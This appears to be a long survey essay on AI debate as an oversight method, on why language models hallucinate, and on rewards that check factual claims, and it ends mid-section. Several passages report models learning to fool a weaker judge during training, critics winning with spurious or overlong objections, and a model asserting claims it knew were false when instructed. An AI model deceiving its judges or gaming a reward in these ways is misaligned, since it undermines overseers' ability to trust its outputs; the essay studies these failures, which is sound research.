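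A verified quotation can still support a false claim, as the isotope lesson shows. In another debate, about what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier, one debater attributed to Paul the narrator's line about scouting for "thrill tourists". The opponent pointed this out but never quoted enough of the conversation to prove it. The judge chose the wrong answer, partly because the program had marked the whole line as genuine. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer had chosen its evidence badly.

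### Where debate's advantage shrank

The earlier study by Michael and colleagues used the same kind of question but mostly human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. With human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4 in those roles, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is no real difference.

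GPT-4 was not good at deceiving judges. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it defended the right one. Human consultants defending wrong answers fooled the judges 40% of the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore depends partly on how well the consultant can deceive, and current models are probably much better at this than GPT-4 was in 2023.

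More evidence didn't make the judges more accurate either. Human consultants quoted an average of 402 characters per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters combined. Judges had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But when no text was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer without help. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 did not clearly improve, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse when it judged copies of itself. Three rounds of argument were no better than one.

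In other cases, the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how a chatbot behaves. When it argued alone, as a consultant, judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they rejected many more wrong answers, but also more right ones. On questions without a hidden text, the model's choice was right 84% of the time, so the right answers judges rejected offset the wrong ones they caught, and overall accuracy was no better than in consultancy.

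In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about stories the judge couldn't see. Training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, even though the reward depended only on the judge's confidence, not on the right answer. Accuracy did not improve in the same way when they trained a consultant, a model that argues without an opponent.

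They also tested what an opponent actually contributes:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from hearing a case for each answer. Letting each side reply to the other added only two points, and single-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were just as accurate. Debate worked in these experiments mainly because the right answer usually had better evidence, which weakens the idea that it works because opponents expose false details.

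An opponent may still affect what a model learns. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before this training. Trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that change was barely significant, and they repeated themselves more. A model that faces an opponent seems to have more reason to look for real evidence.

### People judging claims about the world

Stories are convenient for experiments because everything a judge needs is in one text. Most factual questions can't be answered from a single text, and people often already have opinions about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19. Human judges' accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a consultancy.

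*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words. The debates involved no hidden text, so judges had no verified quotations to rely on. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate.

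Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left people wrong more than two times in five. With consultancy, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is encouraging for debate, but less than the 16-point gain suggests, because the debate group happened to start about ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The percentages imply roughly 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other. With groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance.

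Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining several judges' answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident judges. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

Model judges gave less consistent results. With no instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who used models as judges to save money could therefore get a worse training signal than if the judge had answered without reading a debate.

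### When the critic can fool the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In the study, one model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the objections without testing them. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, mainly because the critic gave them something concrete to check, such as an input that made a program fail. Further rounds of argument made no measurable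 difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the tasks didn't involve factual claims, but the same explanation would apply to them: a critic's objection that the Harlow and Petersen trial doesn't exist would help only if it were correct and the judge checked it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), is the clearest test so far of what happens during training. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) uses a model in place of human raters. The researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, its writer earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

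Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate, because the model was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from checking the answers directly. Some of the delay in fooling the judge may come from other differences in training. The version with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model, and only half of each batch trained it to write solutions.

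The critic also needed restraints. In early runs with no word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead models to fool the judge unless developers add such limits. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

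A critic trained to convince a judge is rewarded for persuasive objections, whether or not they are true. If the judge can't check those objections, adding a critic may remove some invented facts from the answers but introduce criticism of faults that don't exist.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Even an honest and capable opponent can lose to a long enough argument. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. One debater breaks a question into many smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can find the false one in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this problem with factoring.

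Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two different large primes. To support the claim, the debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a hundred ranges and says that each range contains no factor. Ninety-nine of these statements are true. The opponent can quickly show with a standard test that the number isn't prime. But to say which statement is false, the opponent would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for very large numbers. If the rules require the opponent to point to a specific error, the false argument goes unrefuted.

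In prover-estimator debate, the opponent estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true, so it doesn't have to find the error. If no efficient method can tell the hundred claims apart, the opponent can give each one 99%. These estimates imply that about one claim is false, which is enough to reject the conclusion. The debater can try again by breaking one of the claims into another hundred parts that are just as hard to tell apart. With $q$ parts at each step, this makes the opponent's estimate wrong by at most $1/q^2$, or one in ten thousand here. Errors this small matter only if the conclusion depends on tiny differences in the estimates.

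An answer full of facts presents a milder version of the problem. A debater can invent the Harlow and Petersen trial in one sentence. The opponent has to repeat the claim, say that the trial doesn't exist and give the judge some reason to believe the denial. If each invention takes 20 words and each reply takes 50, a debater with 150 words can invent seven facts, but an opponent with the same limit can answer only three.

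Whether this pays depends on how the judge treats a debater who is caught. If the opponent has a chance $p$ of exposing each of $m$ inventions, and the chances are independent, it exposes at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

At $p = 20\%$, a debater who invents one fact gets caught 20% of the time, and one who invents seven gets caught at least once 79% of the time. Inventing many facts would be very risky if the judge rejected everything from a debater caught doing it. But if the judge discarded only the exposed claims, between five and six of the seven would remain on average, so the debater would gain by inventing more.

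Human judges seem closer to the strict kind. Michael and colleagues didn't tell their judges to punish lies heavily, but the judges usually decided against a debater caught in an obvious lie. Model judges may be more forgiving, since Khan and colleagues found that they sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

An opponent who couldn't identify the false claims could also estimate how likely each claim is to be true. In the most persuasive political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, so an opponent could tell the judge to treat every claim as only 70% likely to be true. A conclusion that needed all of the claims would then look very doubtful, while one that needed only a few might survive. However, true claims would lose credibility too.

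Invented facts are easier to detect than the error in the factoring example, because someone with a search engine can often discover that a trial doesn't exist. Proving it to the judge is harder. A debater could quote Eddie's dinner conversation, but there is no document to quote showing that Harlow and Petersen never ran a trial. The judge would also need to search, or to trust an automatic check of the claim.

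The opponent also has to recognise that a detail may be false. In most of these experiments, the debaters are copies of the same model. If one copy invents a trial that it could recognise as false, the other copy probably could too. But if the model has wrongly learned that the trial took place, both copies are likely to make the same mistake. Debate should therefore work better against deception than against hallucination when the opponent has no source to consult.

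## Confident guessing without any human approval

A model may invent facts even if nobody has rewarded it for pleasing or persuading people. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each made up a different title and gave the wrong year, and two named the wrong university.

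Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to the initial training on text and to tests that mark every answer right or wrong. Neither cause requires human raters. If these causes account for most invented detail, taking approval out of training would not get rid of it. The examples don't show whether they do, because all of these chatbots had been through several kinds of training.

### Why text prediction produces false statements

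In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that has read only true statements can still make false ones. They do this by comparing the task of writing a statement with that of judging whether a statement is valid.

Suppose there is a fixed set of plausible statements, of which $|V|$ are valid and $|E|$ are errors. Half of a test consists of valid statements, as often as the training text contains them, and the other half consists of errors picked at random. The model serves as the judge, and it accepts a statement if it would write that statement with a probability above $1/|E|$. Then

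$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes the statements it accepts and how often they appear in the training text.

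The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the judge accepts makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with more than twice that probability. The model gives very little probability to each valid statement that the judge rejects, although together these statements may be common in the training text. If the model is well calibrated, it must give the missing probability to other statements below the threshold, and most of those are errors.

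For example, a birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that has never seen someone's birthday might spread its guesses evenly, giving each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The formula then implies an error rate of at least 99.73%. The true rate, 364 out of 365, is the same to two decimal places.

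For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate depends on how many of them the training text mentions only once. Alan Turing found that the share of observations in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see more new ones. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact lower bound is weaker for small samples, at about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million.

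Their revised article, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, cites later experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns that largely confirm this relationship. It also acknowledges that invented citations fit the theory poorly. Academic works usually appear many times, on personal web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so few should be one-off facts, yet models are notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Their theory therefore explains a wrong birthday better than the Harlow and Petersen trial.

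Kalai and colleagues dispute other researchers' claim that hallucination is inevitable. They argue that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a fixed database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". Their bound applies to well-calibrated models, which abstain only about as often as the training text does. It shows that guesses about unfamiliar facts will often be wrong, but it doesn't explain why later training would make a model guess more. In Naboulsi's study, the models rarely cited anything until developers had trained them further.

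### What right-or-wrong scoring rewards

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns none, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. The tests also reward specific answers. If a question asks for a date, "30 September" might score a point, but "sometime in autumn" won't.

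Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates answers to real users' questions from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. WildBench is closer to an approval reward than to an exam, so it supports both explanations.

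The remedy is to charge for mistakes. Let $c$ be the model's confidence that its answer is right. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile when

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $c > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. (The 2025 preprint gives the cost as 2 by mistake.)

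The earlier worked example shows how this compares with approval. Its starting model hedged half the time, and 40% of its specific answers were right. Suppose the model can't tell which ones are right, so training can change only how often it answers specifically. A specific answer then earns an average of 0.4 points under right-or-wrong scoring, and a hedge earns nothing.

| Reward, at $\beta = 1$ | Hedged | Correct and specific | Wrong and specific |
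|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Raters reward any specific answer | 27% | 29% | 44% |
| Only correct answers score | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| Correct answers score 1, wrong ones cost 3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |

So right-or-wrong scoring can produce more false answers without any human raters, although in this example it adds fewer than unchecked approval does. If the model could tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, the same scoring would cut wrong answers to 22%. Training can achieve that on repeated questions, because the model learns the answers, but not on new questions about obscure facts.

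The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it made nearly four times as many errors. Subtracting 0.09 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

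The researchers then told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. But its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, which suggests that only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was correct. Changing the stated scoring was enough to cause this increase in wrong answers, without any retraining.

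Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The wrong-answer rates below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
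| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed many more wrong answers than correct ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.

When the questions stated the penalty for mistakes, the safeguard improved every model's score. It did so even when the penalty was zero, but for that case the researchers used a version that picked the better of two answers and never abstained. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have scored higher by declining every question, so stating the penalty wasn't enough to make them guess sensibly.

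These experiments show that common scores favour guessing, but because they involved no training, they don't show that the scores caused the models to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by benchmark results, which is plausible but hard to test from outside. They also note that users rarely state a penalty in real conversations, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedges such as "I would guess".

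They also read earlier research as showing that RLHF is among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, which counts against the approval hypothesis. However, their examples are conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which raters have a good chance of recognising. A rater is much less likely to recognise that a trial with 212 runners was invented.

### Reasoning models trained on checked answers

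Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the result. If human approval were the only cause of invented facts, this training should not add to them.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, seemed to be a counterexample. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) compares it with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last two columns are based on the assumption that the published rates are shares of all questions.

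| Benchmark and model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more false ones. On PersonQA, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, with 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. The share of its answers that were correct fell, probably because o1 had been right not to answer the additional questions. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the cause. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of training on checked answers, so o3's extra guesses could have come from some other change.

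Later studies disagree about whether reasoning models hallucinate more, as the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes. Yao, Liu and colleagues found in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) that the answer depended on whether a model had been through both stages of reasoning training, imitation and reinforcement learning, or only one. They asked reasoning models factual questions without web search and compared each with the closest available model that had no reasoning training. These are some of their results.

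| Reasoning training | Models compared | Correct on SimpleQA | Correct on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Imitation only | Llama-3.1-8B → version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

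Accuracy rose on both benchmarks for all four models that had imitated examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. Those six comparisons come closest to testing a correctness reward by itself, and they suggest that such a reward can make a model's factual answers less accurate.

But accuracy is a poor measure of invention, because it also falls when a model says "I don't know" more often. Yao and colleagues also found that some models repeated the same flawed idea in a loop, and that some gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. In one of the comparisons where accuracy rose, the "before" model was Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off, so the gain came from reasoning before answering, not from training.

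*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared the same two DeepSeek models and found the opposite, with DeepSeek-R1 hallucinating more than DeepSeek-V3 on the paper's three benchmarks. One benchmark measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and another tests whether it can judge which of two answers is true. A model could easily get better at recalling obscure facts and worse at rejecting plausible falsehoods, so both papers may be right.

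Li and Ng also offer a mathematical explanation. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$ and only correct answers earn a reward, most attempts at a hard question teach it nothing. In the simplest version of the training method, the variance of an update divided by its squared average is

$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

which is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right 1% of the time. On hard questions, learning therefore comes in rare, large jumps. The model also has to keep trying varied answers to find a correct one, which leaves more room for false ones. If it settles on the same wrong answer every time, it never earns a reward and stops learning. This explains why wrong answers persist better than it explains why a model would start to give more of them.

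### Unchecked details around a correct answer

A reward for the final answer may say nothing about the sentences that lead up to it. In a widely used training method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm gives each one an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose four answers discuss whether caffeine helps distance runners, and the checker gives 1 to the two that conclude it does and 0 to the others. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Every word in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If a correct answer cites Harlow and Petersen, training makes the citation more likely along with the conclusion. Training also makes a true fact about caffeine less likely if it appears in a wrong answer.

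Under the covariance rule that Shapira and colleagues derived, a reward for correct answers makes invented citations more common only if answers that contain them are correct more often than other answers. If both kinds of answer are correct equally often, training will reinforce some inventions and discourage others, with little change on average. A reward for approval is more worrying because raters may like the citation itself.

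Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and found that most of the errors came from false steps in the reasoning. Because they chose only questions that DeepSeek-R1 had failed, the result doesn't show how often it makes such errors. When they trained models with an extra reward for reasoning steps that the evidence supported, the models hallucinated less and improved at mathematical reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also attributes much of the hallucination in reasoning models to false statements within the reasoning. Methods that check only the answer miss these statements. They do less harm if the user sees only the conclusion, but a chatbot may repeat them in its explanation.

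How a test grades long answers also affects the incentive to add detail. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, a five-claim answer contains at least one false claim 23% of the time and a twenty-claim answer 64% of the time. A grader who failed any answer with a mistake would favour the short one, but a grader who checked only the conclusion would ignore the other claims, so adding them would not lower the model's score.

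In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, individual claims were also less accurate when the requested length was greater, with no change in training. Training for human approval therefore can't be the direct cause of that drop, though it may lead models to write longer answers. Kalai and colleagues count any answer containing a falsehood as an error, but accept that counting the errors would be more natural for something like a biography.

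### Hallucination and abstention in 2026

Recent models make fewer factual errors, but they haven't consistently become more likely to abstain. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, as in an earlier Anthropic card, the extra incorrect answers slightly outnumbered the extra correct ones. OpenAI saw much the same pattern when it compared o3 with o1.

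Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew were false, if it judged them fairly harmless. A test of factual recall would not detect this kind of deception.

Other models have improved more clearly. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Sonnet 5 was much better than Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination and sycophancy. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on a revised version of SimpleQA. On hard questions in 12 languages, 12.1% of its answers were wrong, the lowest rate among the models compared.

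A model with a low error rate per claim can still have a much higher error rate per response. AIgazine reports that in an OpenAI test modelled on real ChatGPT conversations, 0.8% of claims by GPT-5.2 Thinking were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The figures for GPT-5.1 Thinking were 1.5% and 8.8%, so the rate for claims fell by almost half and the rate for responses by about a third. An automatic grader with web access checked the responses.

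Companies choose their own tests and settings, so comparing one company's figures with another's is risky. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations. OpenAI's announcement gave each score as the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. Users may see a different error rate when the model uses less effort.

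### Telling guessing apart from approval

Comparing a model before and after all its later training can't separate these explanations, because that training usually combines several rewards. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but much less closely afterwards. The chart shows that later training can distort a model's confidence, but not which reward was responsible.

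Comparing checkpoints from each training stage is more useful. In Naboulsi's study, most of the rise in fake citations came before preference training, which counts against approval as the main cause. The comparison is still hard to interpret because each stage also uses different data.

A better experiment would train several copies of one model on the same questions, each with a different reward. One copy would learn from raters who couldn't check facts, another from right-or-wrong scoring, and another from scoring that penalised mistakes. The researchers would keep the optimisation pressure equal, then ask all the copies new, open-ended questions and count the claims each copy made and how many it invented. They would also need to compare answers with similar numbers of claims, so that longer answers didn't seem less truthful just because they contained more claims.

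If right-or-wrong scoring is the main cause, the copy trained on it should invent about as many facts as the copy trained on approval, and the copy penalized for mistakes should invent fewer. If approval is the main cause, the copy trained on approval should invent clearly more than the others. If pretraining matters most, all the copies should make similar mistakes when a question requires details they haven't learned.

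Wen and colleagues came close to this design when they trained the same models on correctness as well as on approval, but they didn't count invented details. Their reading model also couldn't abstain, because it had to choose one of two answers.

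## Rewards that check individual claims

A reward for the final answer leaves the details around it unchecked, so researchers have built rewards that check whether every factual claim in a long answer is correct. These rewards directly target invented details, but a model can also score well by saying less or by saying things that are true but useless.

### From an answer to a score

Most of these rewards build on FActScore or VERISCORE, which split an answer into short claims, look for evidence and label each claim as supported or unsupported. The coffee answer might be split into "Harlow and Petersen published a trial in 2014", "The trial had 212 runners" and "Caffeine cut 10-kilometre times by 6.8%". A formula turns the labels into a score, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

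Splitting can introduce errors. In the hand audit by Amatya and colleagues, both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items extracted as claims weren't claims. Splitting can also lose meaning. A system might split "The runners drank coffee and therefore ran faster" into the claims that they drank coffee and that they ran faster, which could both be true even if the coffee did nothing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

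Searching is probably the weakest step. If the search finds nothing, a true claim gets the same label as a false one. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, passages from a person's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the biographical claims that web search supported. A model trained against the Wikipedia passages would learn to leave out many true facts. *FARCA* (2026) partly addresses this problem by giving a fact less weight when its label is less reliable.

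Checking is also expensive. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites a cost of about $2,000 for people to check 505 biographies, with professionals taking roughly nine minutes on each. Software is cheaper but can still be too slow for training. VERISCORE originally took about two minutes per answer. For *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, researchers at Meta cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, but they needed 32 processors for checking alone, as many as they used to update the model.

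### Five claims or twenty

The obvious way to score an answer is by the share of its claims that are true, which researchers usually call factual precision. This score can favor answers that say less. Suppose answer A makes five claims, all true, and answer B makes 20, of which 15 are true. A scores 100% and B scores 75%, although B contains three times as many true facts. An answer with one safe claim would also score 100%. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models do learn to avoid hallucinations by reducing the information density of their answers.

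Another approach gives one point for each true claim and subtracts $\lambda$ points for each false one. A then scores 5 and B scores $15 - 5\lambda$, so they tie at $\lambda = 2$, and A scores higher if $\lambda$ is any larger. As with penalties for wrong guesses, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is likely enough to be true. At $\lambda = 2$ the threshold is two thirds, the same as the share of B's 15 extra claims that are true. By choosing $\lambda$, a developer therefore decides how much false information to accept in exchange for more true information. The reward doesn't measure whether the information is useful, so "coffee is a drink" earns a full point.

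The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* has separate terms for accuracy, detail and relevance:

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + a\ln(1+S) + bJ$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims, $S$ is the number of supported claims, and $J$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The constants $a$ and $b$ weight the last two terms. Adding 1 to the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the score of very short answers. The first term is 0.83 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.50 for the single safe claim. B scores higher than A only if $a$ is above about 0.12, assuming $J$ is the same for both.

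### What training on checked claims achieved

In 2023, Tian and colleagues showed that they could make a model more accurate by using automatic checks to train it. They generated ten biographies for each of 296 well-known people, compared the claims with Wikipedia, and paired more accurate biographies with less accurate ones. They then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model.

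For 59 other people, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had averaged 12.2 true and 5.2 false claims per biography after ordinary fine-tuning. After retraining, it averaged 17.1 true and 2.0 false, and accuracy per claim rose from 70% to 90%. Human checkers found a similar gain in accuracy with the older Llama 1, from 58% to 85%. The researchers measured relevance but not overall helpfulness, and GPT-4 rated most of the retrained Llama 1's answers less conversational.

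Tian and colleagues trained on a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the system checks new answers throughout training, which gives the model more opportunities to exploit the checker. For example, in an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The table shows the effects of different versions of the reward on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six sets of questions.

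| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Accuracy per claim | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | n/a |
| Accuracy | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail ($a = 0.01$) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three ($a = 0.1$) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

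Rewarding accuracy alone didn't reduce the number of true claims, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator. But when GPT-4o compared the answers, it usually preferred the original model's. Adding a small reward for detail improved both factual measures, but GPT-4o then chose the trained model's answers even less often, because the model padded them with true but less relevant statements. The relevance term largely fixed this, so the main version of the method sets the detail weight to zero.

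*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents, and the reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so padding an answer can't make up for an error. This method is also two to four times as fast as checking each claim. Chen and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B with different rewards and tested them on long factual answers and on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares their answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

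| Reward | Share of claims that were false | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Language-model judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| VERISCORE | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the no-contradictions reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of true claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). False claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. This result depended on a KL penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. With a smaller penalty, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers. The researchers also stopped training if a model's score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why it kept its other abilities.

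The second row is directly relevant to the approval hypothesis because it compares copies of one model trained with different rewards. Rewarding overall quality raised the share of false claims by 3.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and by 1.9 points in the smaller Qwen3-4B. These increases fit the hypothesis, but they are modest, and a language model, not a person, judged the responses. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

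### Repeating the results

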